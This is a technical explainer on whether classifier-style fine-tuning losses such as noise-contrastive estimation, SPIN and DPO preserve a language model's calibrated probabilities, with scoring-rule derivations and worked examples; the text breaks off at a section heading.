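# Do classifier-style alignment losses preserve a language model's calibrated uncertainty?

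## What do calibration, proper scoring and classifier-style training mean?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. If its replies to a medical question are split between two diagnoses, the share of replies giving each diagnosis can serve as an estimate of how likely that diagnosis is, provided the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct.

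Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text and then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The first stage uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the observed text. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Several tuning methods instead train the model as a binary classifier, a system that sorts examples into two classes. The classes are either human responses and the model's own, or responses that people preferred and responses they rejected. This kind of loss might also reward correct probabilities, or it might push the model to put all its probability on its most likely answer, depending on what quantity the classifier estimates.

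Calibration helps users decide which individual answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, a user knows which answers to check. If the other is equally confident in every answer, its accuracy figure doesn't help the user judge any particular one. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration figures.

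Users cannot easily make up for the gap themselves. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments in which 301 participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When one GPT-3.5 answer was right and another was wrong, the model's internal probabilities ranked the right one higher about 75% of the time. Participants' judgements did so about 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Longer explanations raised trust without making people any better at spotting errors. The models are old by now, but a model of any age can hold usable information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader.

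### From a distribution over responses to a confidence

In the language of reinforcement learning, the model being tuned is a policy. Write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The policy produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A multiple-choice question can be answered with a single token, and that token's probability is a natural measure of confidence. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three responses with one meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to each question and reduce each response to a short answer, using simple text matching or a second language model. The semantic confidence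 is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so if 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", it is 70%. The policy is calibrated in this sense if the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and the same holds at other confidence levels.

A policy can also hedge by putting its doubt into words. One that always replies "probably Paris, but I am not certain" has a semantic confidence of 100%, even though every reply expresses doubt. Spread across answers and verbal hedging can therefore vary independently, and measuring one gives little information about the other.

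To check calibration over a whole test set, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

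ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report average confidence minus average accuracy. They asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence as a number. Average confidence was 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. When the models had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, their average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy science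 questions, most of the models were underconfident.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is informative. If a model is right on 70% of questions and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Such a model lacks sharpness, the forecasters' term for how concentrated forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which is one reason to compare values only within a study. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant, SmoothECE, whose values are not interchangeable with those of binned ECE.

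### Calibrated to the truth, or to the writers?

All the calculations use the same example, a type of question with two possible answers, A and B, where nothing in the wording reveals which is right. The right answer is A for 60% of these questions and B for 40%. The people who write the training responses know more than the prompt contains and always write the right answer, so their responses are 60% A and 40% B. The target distribution is the distribution that such human or expert responses come from, and its samples are called target samples.

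Here a policy that copies the target distribution is also calibrated to the truth, because it gives A on 60% of its samples and A is right 60% of the time. This depends on the writers being right. Suppose that B is always correct but 60% of writers repeat a popular mistake and say A. A policy that matches them perfectly has 60% confidence in A, which is never correct. A loss can therefore fit the target distribution perfectly and still leave the policy miscalibrated about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and a model first learns the distribution of that text.

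Some researchers would reverse the priority. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree because a case is ambiguous, the spread of their labels is itself the ground truth, and training on a single winning label discards it. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) similarly argues that scoring confidence against a majority vote makes little sense if the minority had good reasons. The choice of standard also affects how to correct a model's confidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction, flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one factor. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that it leaves them too sharp when annotators disagree.

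This seems right for judgements of tone or quality, but not for questions with a checkable answer, where a split among writers is only evidence about the fact, and sometimes poor evidence. Matching the target distribution and being calibrated to the truth are best treated as separate properties, and a training loss can directly produce only the first.

### Scoring rules and the 60/40 question

A scoring rule assigns a penalty L(q, y) to a forecast q when outcome y occurs. If the outcomes really follow the distribution p, the expected penalty is

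L(q; p) = Σ p(y) × L(q, y), with the sum running over all outcomes y.

The rule is proper if L(p; p) ≤ L(q; p) for every p and q, so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only at q = p. Gneiting and Raftery define propriety for rewards to maximise, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the later literature has switched to penalties. The two versions differ only in sign.

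Now let q be the probability that a policy places on A in the 60/40 question. Log loss, the two-answer case of cross-entropy, charges −log q when A is right and −log(1 − q) when B is right. Its expected value is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The slope is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting A as 1 and B as 0. Its expected value is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², or 0.24 + (q − 0.6)², so its minimum is also at q = 0.6.

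A more intuitive idea is to make the reward equal to the probability the policy placed on the right answer. The expected reward of this linear score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which rises steadily with q and is highest at q = 1. Each unit of probability moved from B to A adds 0.6 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.4, however much has already been moved.

| Probability on A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
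|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.250 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.330 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.400 | 0.60 |

The linear score penalises a policy for spreading probability across answers, even when the spread is exactly right. Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, give the general result for yes/no forecasts: whatever the true probability, the best report under this score is 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same fault in forecasts of continuous quantities, where the linear score encourages forecasters to put too much weight on the peaks of the distribution. The zero-one score, which checks only whether the favoured answer was right, is proper but not strictly proper. Any q above 0.5 earns the same average score of 0.6, so the correct spread is neither rewarded nor penalised.

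The linear score is easy to adopt by accident. Suppose a trainer samples one answer per question and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that answers A with probability q then has an average reward of 0.4 + 0.2q, the last column of the table. A perfectly calibrated 60/40 policy gets 52% of its sampled answers right, and one that always says A gets 60%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) criticise this standard reward for reasoning models because it gives a lucky guess the same score as a confident correct answer. Kalai and colleagues find a similar incentive in benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

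Some researchers choose the linear score deliberately, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes this plain-probability loss as "recently popularized". In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced −log p with 1 − p for each token when fine-tuning on demonstrations. For one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the change raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 22.7% to 36.5%. It made almost no difference on medical questions, and log loss did better on puzzles unlike anything in the model's earlier training.

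Their analysis of the gradients, the directions in which training moves the model, helps explain the gains. When the observed token has probability p, log loss pushes its score up with strength 1 − p, whereas the linear loss pushes with strength p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. If the model has already learned the subject, ignoring such unlikely tokens filters out noise. On the 60/40 question, the average push towards A under log loss is 0.6 − q, which reaches zero at the correct probability, q = 0.6. Under the linear loss it is 0.2q(1 − q), which stays positive until q reaches 1. The accuracy gains are real, but they are not evidence that the resulting probabilities are well calibrated.

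As in the two-answer case, the expected cross-entropy on whole responses is lowest when π equals the target distribution. The log of a product is a sum, so the loss on a response is the sum of the log losses on its tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to connect the loss with semantic calibration. If a policy has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its most probable answer on those questions would lower the loss (in the table, from 0.696 to 0.673). They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers the loss, and they conjecture that ordinary training finds these adjustments when they are easy for the model to learn.

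A proper scoring rule determines the optimum but does not guarantee that training reaches it. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports training text generators from scratch with the log score, the Brier score and a third strictly proper rule. All three have the same optimum, yet training with the Brier score converged most slowly and gave the worst results.

### What a classifier estimates

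Logistic regression is the standard way to train a binary classifier that outputs probabilities. For each input y, the classifier computes a real number f(y), the logit, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The logistic loss is −log σ(f) for members of the first class and −log(1 − σ(f)) for members of the second. This is log loss applied to the forecast "this input belongs to the first class". Since log loss is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest when σ(f(y)) equals the true probability that y belongs to the first class. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) adds that any other strictly proper rule has the same optimum.

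Suppose the first class consists of human responses with distribution p(y), the second of model responses with distribution m(y), and a share a of the training examples is human. By Bayes' rule the odds that a given response y is human are

[a / (1 − a)] × [p(y) / m(y)].

The logit is the log of the odds, so at the optimum

f(y) = log[a / (1 − a)] + log[p(y) / m(y)].

The fraction p(y)/m(y) is a density ratio, the probability of a response under one distribution divided by its probability under another. With equal numbers of human and model examples, the first term is log 1 = 0, so the logit equals the log density ratio, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains. A different proportion of human and model examples shifts every logit by the same constant but does not change the density ratios.

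In the running example, suppose the human responses are 60% A and 40% B, while an overconfident model's are 90% A and 10% B. With equal numbers from each source, a response of A is human with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, and a response of B is human with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The logits are log(2/3) ≈ −0.41 and log 4 ≈ 1.39. A classifier that outputs these probabilities is perfectly calibrated about where a response came from. It gives B 80% because people wrote 80% of the B responses in the mixture, but B is the right answer only 40% of the time.

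If the model's own probabilities are known, multiplying them by the ratios corrects them to the target distribution: 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Without those probabilities the correction is impossible, because a ratio of 4 fits 0.4 against 0.1 as well as 0.04 against 0.01. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning* notes more generally that individual densities cannot be recovered from their ratio. So a proper loss gives a good density ratio, but whether the policy ends up with good probabilities depends on how the method connects the ratio to the policy.

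### Where the policy enters

Language-model tuning makes that connection in three ways. One is self-play fine-tuning, where the policy itself is the classifier that distinguishes human text from model text. The classifier's logits come from the density ratio between the policy and a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before tuning.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy classifies preferred against rejected responses. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, write the loss as the logistic loss of a difference between two log density ratios: log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The usual formula multiplies this difference by a constant, β. *BSO* (2026) reports a proof that this amounts to estimating a density ratio by logistic regression. The underlying log loss is strictly proper, as Zhou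 and colleagues stress, but the probability it scores is the chance that a person picks one response over another. On a 60/40 question that chance need not be 60%, because judges who know only the odds may prefer the answer A every time.

In adversarial training, a separate classifier learns to distinguish human text from model text, and its output determines the policy's reward. The logistic loss trains only the classifier, and the policy's probabilities depend on how the trainer converts the classifier's logit into a reward.

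## Does telling model samples from human samples teach the policy the right probabilities?

Telling model samples from human samples can teach the policy the right probabilities when the policy's own probabilities define the classifier. The loss can then have its minimum exactly at the target distribution, as cross-entropy does. But the best-known method of this kind, self-play fine-tuning, multiplies the classifier's logit by a constant β. With the value its designers used for most of their training, minimising the loss exactly would move the policy far past the target.

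### The policy as its own classifier

Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation in 2010. It fits a probability model by training it to tell data from noise. For a language model, the data are human responses from the target distribution p, and the noise is text sampled from the reference model π_ref. The method needs no separate classifier network. The logit for a response y is the log density ratio between the policy and the reference model (leaving out the prompt x to keep the formulas short):

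f(y) = log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The classifier's probability that a human wrote y is then

σ(f(y)) = π(y) / [π(y) + π_ref(y)].

Training minimises the log loss of these probabilities over equal numbers of human and sampled responses:

L(π) = −E_p[log σ(f(y))] − E_ref[log(1 − σ(f(y)))],

where E_p is the average over human responses and E_ref the average over samples from π_ref.

The optimal logit is log[p(y)/π_ref(y)], and the policy's logit equals it for every response only if π = p. Because π_ref is known, the ratio also determines the policy's probabilities. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, notes that the method shares this property with maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. With unlimited data, each method has a single optimum, at the data distribution.

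If the reference model answers the 60/40 question with A and B equally often, humans wrote 0.6/1.1 = 54.5% of the A responses in the mixture and 0.4/0.9 = 44.4% of the B responses. A policy that puts 60% on A reproduces both figures, and its expected loss is 1.376. The loss is 1.386 at 50%, 1.388 at 70%, 1.588 at 90% and infinite at 100%. Overconfidence raises the loss here, as it does under cross-entropy.

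### Conditions for the right optimum

The result depends on several conditions, and practical methods often break at least one of them.

- The classification loss must be strictly proper, as the logistic loss is.
- The logit must be the log density ratio itself, which means β = 1.
- The negatives, which are the responses the classifier learns to label as machine-written, must come from the distribution in the denominator. If they come from some other distribution m, the optimum is proportional to π_ref × p/m instead of p.
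- The reference model must give some probability to every response that humans write. If it gives a response none, any positive probability under the policy makes the ratio infinite, and the loss is the same whether the policy gives that response 1% or 30%.
- The policy must be flexible enough to represent the target distribution, and training must have enough data and time to find the minimum.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the loss to language models and includes a constant in the logit to account for classes of unequal size. The paper proves that the optimum of this loss is the target distribution.

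Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, prove the same for image generators and also work out what happens when β is not 1. For a suitable weighting of the two classes, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − 1/β) × p(y)^(1/β).

A β below 1 makes the policy "overshoot" the data distribution, exaggerating every difference between that distribution and the reference model. Zheng and colleagues typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1 because the log-probability of an image can be in the thousands, which pushes the sigmoid into its flat regions and leaves almost no gradient. They acknowledge that their training does not converge to the data distribution, but their images improved anyway. They compare the overshoot to the guidance methods that image generators use to suppress unlikely outputs. The same sharpening is a fault in a policy whose probabilities are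 supposed to express uncertainty.

The reference model must cover every human response, and it does, because a language model gives every token some probability. But finite samples still cause a problem, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe as a "density chasm" in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*. When two distributions lie far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio badly. Exponentially more data reduces the error only linearly. The problem becomes serious when the gap, measured as the average log density ratio, exceeds a few tens of nats (units of natural logarithm). Long responses can easily reach that gap, since a difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 300 tokens. This is a good reason to choose a reference model close to the target, and after supervised fine-tuning the closest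 one available is usually the policy itself.

### Contrasting a policy with a fresh copy of itself

Goodfellow studied self-contrastive estimation, in which the trainer copies the model after every learning step and uses the copy to generate the next negatives. The average gradient in this method is half the maximum-likelihood gradient.

To see why, start with the downhill direction of L for any fixed reference model, which Zheng and colleagues also derive:

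−∇L = Σ [1 − σ(f(y))] × [p(y) − π(y)] × ∇log π(y).

The first factor is the classifier's probability that y came from the reference model. Immediately after copying, π and π_ref are equal, so this factor is ½ for every response. The direction splits into two sums:

½ Σ p(y) ∇log π(y) − ½ Σ π(y) ∇log π(y).

In the second sum, π(y) ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y). The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero. This leaves ½ E_p[∇log π(y)], half the gradient that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would follow on the same human responses. The argument requires every response to have a positive probability, so that the logarithms exist. It also requires the copy to stay frozen while the policy changes. If the copy changed with the policy, the classifier would output ½ for any parameters and the gradient would be zero.

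If the trainer renewed the copy after every update, this form of classifier training would make the same updates on average as SFT at half the learning rate. The model's own samples would add only noise. Goodfellow points out that the two objectives still differ. Maximum likelihood keeps one objective throughout, whereas each new copy creates a new one. Each new objective starts at the same value because the classifier cannot yet distinguish the policy from its copy, so the loss doesn't show whether the policy is getting closer to the target.

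Practical methods keep the same copy for hundreds or thousands of updates. As the policy moves away from that copy, the first factor varies between responses, and training follows a different path from SFT. With β = 1 the endpoint is still correct, because the second factor is zero for every response when π = p.

Yu and colleagues give another way to get close to the maximum-likelihood gradient, and it works with an old reference model. If the negatives get M times the weight of the human responses, the first factor becomes M / [M + π(y)/π_ref(y)], which approaches 1 for every response as M grows. A larger M also makes the gradient noisier. They estimate that with n samples, the best M is at most a small multiple of √n.

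### How self-play fine-tuning works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied the idea to language models under the name SPIN. The method starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and needs no data beyond the demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Freeze the current policy, π_t, and sample a response y′ from it for each prompt in the demonstration set.
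2. Pair each sample with the demonstration y for the same prompt.
3. Train a new policy, starting from π_t, to minimise the loss below.
4. Replace π_t with the new policy and begin the next round.

The loss is

L_SPIN(π) = E[ℓ(β log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)])], with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)).

This is a paired version of the classification task, in which the classifier receives two responses and has to pick the human one. The formula is the same as DPO's, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one.

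Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players. One player learns a score f that is high for human responses and low for model samples. The other looks for the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_t, which measures how far the policy is from π_t. A small β makes this penalty weak and so allows large moves away from π_t. The best policy for the second player is proportional to π_t(y) × exp(f(y)/β). If the first player may use only scores of the form β log[π(y)/π_t(y)], that best policy is π itself, so training one network updates both players. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation in tutorial form.

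Chen and colleagues took their demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the target distribution was another language model's output. A perfect match would have given the policy that model's uncertainty, including any miscalibration.

The first update in a round again points in the SFT direction. At the start π equals π_t, so both log ratios are zero for every pair, and the slope of ℓ at zero is −½. The downhill direction is

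(β/2) × (E_p[∇log π(y)] − E_π_t[∇log π(y′)]).

The second average is zero for the same reason as before, which leaves β/2 times the SFT gradient, or a twentieth of it when β = 0.1. This scaling matters little because SPIN's optimiser, RMSProp, rescales gradients by their recent magnitude.

The calculation uses only the slope of ℓ at zero, so any smooth decreasing loss with a negative slope there would give the same initial update direction, whether or not it is proper. A good initial direction is therefore no evidence that training will end at the right probabilities.

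### A theorem about where training stops

Chen and colleagues' main theorem covers every loss ℓ that is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero, assuming that the network can represent the target distribution. If π_t equals the target, keeping π_t minimises the loss for every β; otherwise, there is some β for which it does not.

The proof of the first half uses symmetry. When humans and the policy have the same distribution, each pair is as likely to occur in one order as in the other, so every increase of t on one pair comes with a decrease of t on the same pair in reverse order. By convexity, ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) is never less than 2ℓ(0), the value for an unchanged policy. For the second half, Chen and colleagues show that moving directly to the target gives a lower loss than staying unchanged if β is small enough.

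The paper concludes that training stops only when the policy matches the target. This is weaker than properness, which requires the loss to be minimized at the target wherever the policy starts. The theorem guarantees that training will change a mismatched policy, at least for a suitable β, but it doesn't limit what the policy changes to.

The theorem covers the linear loss, ℓ(t) = 1 − t, but the best policy under that loss always answers A to the 60/40 question. From a 50/50 start, the average gap between human and sampled responses is 0.1 × β × log[q/(1 − q)], where q is the new probability of A, and this gap grows without limit as q approaches 1. Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss because the linear loss is unbounded.

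The theorem also covers the hinge loss, ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), which is zero once a pair's gap reaches 1. With β = 1 and a 50/50 start, its minimum is at 73.1%. A 90/10 target would give the same minimum, because its location depends only on which answer is more common among humans than among the samples. In the next round with the 60/40 target, A is more common among the samples than among humans, so the minimum is back at 50%. The policy would alternate between 50% and 73.1% without settling at 60%. Even if it began at exactly 60%, the loss wouldn't keep it there, because every value from 36% to 80% would have the same hinge loss.

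### Overshoot when β is small

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues prove a sharper result, which gives the exact minimum of each round. Suppose a pair contains the responses y and y′ in unknown order. The odds that y is the human one are

[p(y) × π_t(y′)] / [p(y′) × π_t(y)].

The logistic loss is strictly proper, so it reaches its minimum when the classifier's logit equals the log of these odds for every pair. The logit is β times the difference between two log ratios. Solving for the policy gives

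π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × [p(y)/π_t(y)]^(1/β),

provided the network can represent this distribution. With β = 1, π_t cancels and the policy lands on the target in a single round. The paired loss is then as proper as the unpaired one.

For other values of β, define the error as the log ratio between policy and target, e_t(y) = log[π_t(y)/p(y)]. Taking logs of the update gives

e_{t+1}(y) = (1 − 1/β) × e_t(y) + a constant.

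The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Each exact round therefore multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two answers by 1 − 1/β. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires β > ½. When β is above 1, the policy approaches the target slowly without overshooting. When β is between ½ and 1, it overshoots by less each round. At ½ it swings back and forth forever, and below ½ the swings grow.

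The table follows a policy that starts at 50/50 when the target is 60/40.

| β | Error multiplied by | A after round 1 | A after round 2 | A after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 98.3% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 69.2% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 62.4% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% |

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their first three rounds (iterations 0 to 2). After the first exact round at that value, the policy's odds on A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it has 98.3% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Because the policy now gives A far too often, A becomes strong evidence that a response is machine-written, and the next exact round reduces A's probability to below one in 100 trillion.

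In iteration 3 they raised β to 5.0 because they judged the model close to convergence. They note that a larger β makes each change smaller and training more stable, which agrees with the table. But a round at β = 5 removes only a fifth of the log-odds error left by earlier rounds, so it could not correct an overshoot of this size.

The overconfidence therefore comes from the scaling by β. A classifier that distinguishes human responses from sampled ones can teach the right probabilities at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 its optimum amplifies a modest difference between the policy and its target tenfold.

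### Why real runs do not swing like this

Actual training stops far short of the exact minimum. In the first round, Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over 50,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 updates. Later rounds had twice as many pairs. They used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and cut it to 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the last two rounds. Benchmark scores rose in all four rounds, which would be hard to explain if the policy had been jumping between opposite extremes.

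Stopping early limits the overshoot, but it doesn't move the optimum. Under SFT, the push towards A in the 60/40 question falls to zero at 60%. Under the SPIN loss at β = 0.1, starting from 50/50, the push still has about 90% of its initial strength when the policy reaches 60%, and 45% when it reaches 90%. Where the policy ends up therefore depends on the number of updates and the learning rate, and tuning those settings for accuracy won't necessarily stop it at the calibrated 60%.

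A plateau in accuracy doesn't show that the policy has learned the right probabilities either, because its answers can stop improving while the probabilities behind them are still wrong. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas, reports that exact-match accuracy on one test set rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed within a few tenths of a point. The paper treats this plateau as consistent with SPIN's convergence theory, but accuracy alone can't confirm that the probabilities converged.

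Other groups have found SPIN unstable. In Wang and colleagues' runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, SPIN's average score on ten benchmarks peaked in the third of five rounds and then fell. They and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attribute the instability to the paired form of the loss. Both argue that as samples come to resemble human responses, the loss becomes constant, so every policy is optimal. This follows if each sample is identical to the human response in its pair, but not if only the distributions match. In the 60/40 question, a policy that matches the human distribution still gives a different answer from the human in 48% of pairs, and the logistic loss over those pairs is lowest only when the policy doesn't change.

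Near the target, the curvature of the loss is proportional to β², so the loss is a hundredth as curved at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. Noise in the samples can then move the policy a long way while barely increasing the loss, which may explain the instability at small β. Overshoot is another possible cause, and we can't distinguish the two from benchmark averages.

SPIN also departs from its own theory in how it chooses negatives. After the first round, Chen and colleagues trained on samples from the previous round together with new ones. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, found that the official code draws negatives evenly from the two latest policies, while the loss divides only by the probabilities of the latest. They call this inconsistent. It breaks the condition that negatives must come from the distribution in the denominator,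 and the exact minimum becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × [p(y)/m(y)]^(1/β),

where m is the mixture of the two policies.

Suppose the latest policy gives A 50% of the time and the previous one gave it 70% of the time. An equal mixture of the two gives A 60% of the time, the same rate as the humans. The classifier can't distinguish the mixture from the human samples on this question, so the policy stays at 50% whatever the value of β, and a single round at β = 1 no longer reaches the target. The target is still a fixed point, because if the policy settled there, both halves of the mixture would match it too.

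Alami and colleagues nevertheless found that the mixture improved benchmark performance with a 2-billion-parameter model. They also tested an extra penalty for moving away from the original base model, which amounts to replacing π_t in the denominator with a blend of π_t and that model. The update formula implies that if training under this penalty settles, it settles at a blend of the target and the base model. The penalty therefore makes training more stable but the probabilities somewhat less accurate, even in theory.

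Wang and colleagues' method keeps to the conditions more closely. It uses the unpaired loss with β = 1 and takes its negatives only from the latest policy. They prove that a policy which reaches the target stays there in the next round. In their five-round comparison, the average benchmark score rose every round, from 48.4% before training to 52.4% at the end. Using three negatives per human response instead of one gave a better result in the first round, but by the third round the averages were equal. These experiments show that training at β = 1 is workable for language models, but we can't tell from benchmark scores whether the policy's probabilities moved towards the target as the theorem predicts.

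## What probabilities does the policy learn from preference losses such as DPO?

DPO has the same formula as self-play fine-tuning, but its labels come from judges who compare two responses. The policy therefore learns how often judges pick one answer over another and combines this with the reference model's probabilities. The policy's probability for an answer equals the chance that the answer is right only for particular combinations of judges, reference model and β. With other combinations, even a perfectly trained policy is usually overconfident and sometimes underconfident.

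### From a reward to a loss

DPO simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Trainers first use people's comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). They then look for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the policy's average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both stages. Their derivation has three steps:

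1. The policy that maximises this objective is π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)). When the reward from step 2 replaces r, the term with Z cancels, which helps because Z is expensive to compute.

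The preference probability now depends only on the policy, the reference model and β. DPO applies log loss to it:

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])],

where y_w is the response that the judge preferred and y_l is the one that the judge rejected.

### Is this loss proper?

Two of the papers seem to contradict each other on whether DPO's loss is proper. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a DPO-tuned model as "not trained with a proper loss". They see no reason to expect such a model to be calibrated, although their theory doesn't rule it out. Zhou and colleagues rebuild DPO on Savage's 1971 theory of how to elicit probabilities and state that "the log-loss of DPO is strictly proper".

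Both are right because they concern different forecasts. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as ordinary logistic regression and shows that the loss is lowest exactly when the logit equals the log-odds of the preference. DPO is therefore strictly proper for the event "the judge prefers y to y′", whereas calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense concerns the event "the right answer is y".

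Zhou and colleagues find a second proper loss in the KL penalty used to derive DPO. The penalty equals the extra log loss from forecasting the policy's responses with the reference model instead of the policy itself. It treats the policy as the truth and the reference model as the forecast, so it doesn't compare the policy with the right answers either.

Wills and colleagues also stress that DPO's decisions depend on density ratios, not on the policy's raw probabilities. Suppose the reference model answers A 10% of the time and B otherwise, and judges prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, the best policy under DPO answers A about 14% of the time. This policy reflects the judges' preference by raising A's probability relative to B's, but it still answers B six times out of seven.

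If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the policy's accuracy at predicting the judges' choices is provably within √(2ε) of the best possible. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee "calibration" of a loss, but they use the word in a different sense, and the guarantee doesn't establish whether 70% confidence corresponds to 70% accuracy.

A perfectly trained DPO policy contains a calibrated forecast of the judges' choices, but recovering it requires the reference model and β. If the policy gives A 98.3% of the time, the reference model gives it 50% of the time and β is 0.1, the forecast chance that judges choose A is σ(0.1 × log 57.7), or 60%, rather than the 98.3% seen by sampling from the policy alone.

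### The 60/40 question again

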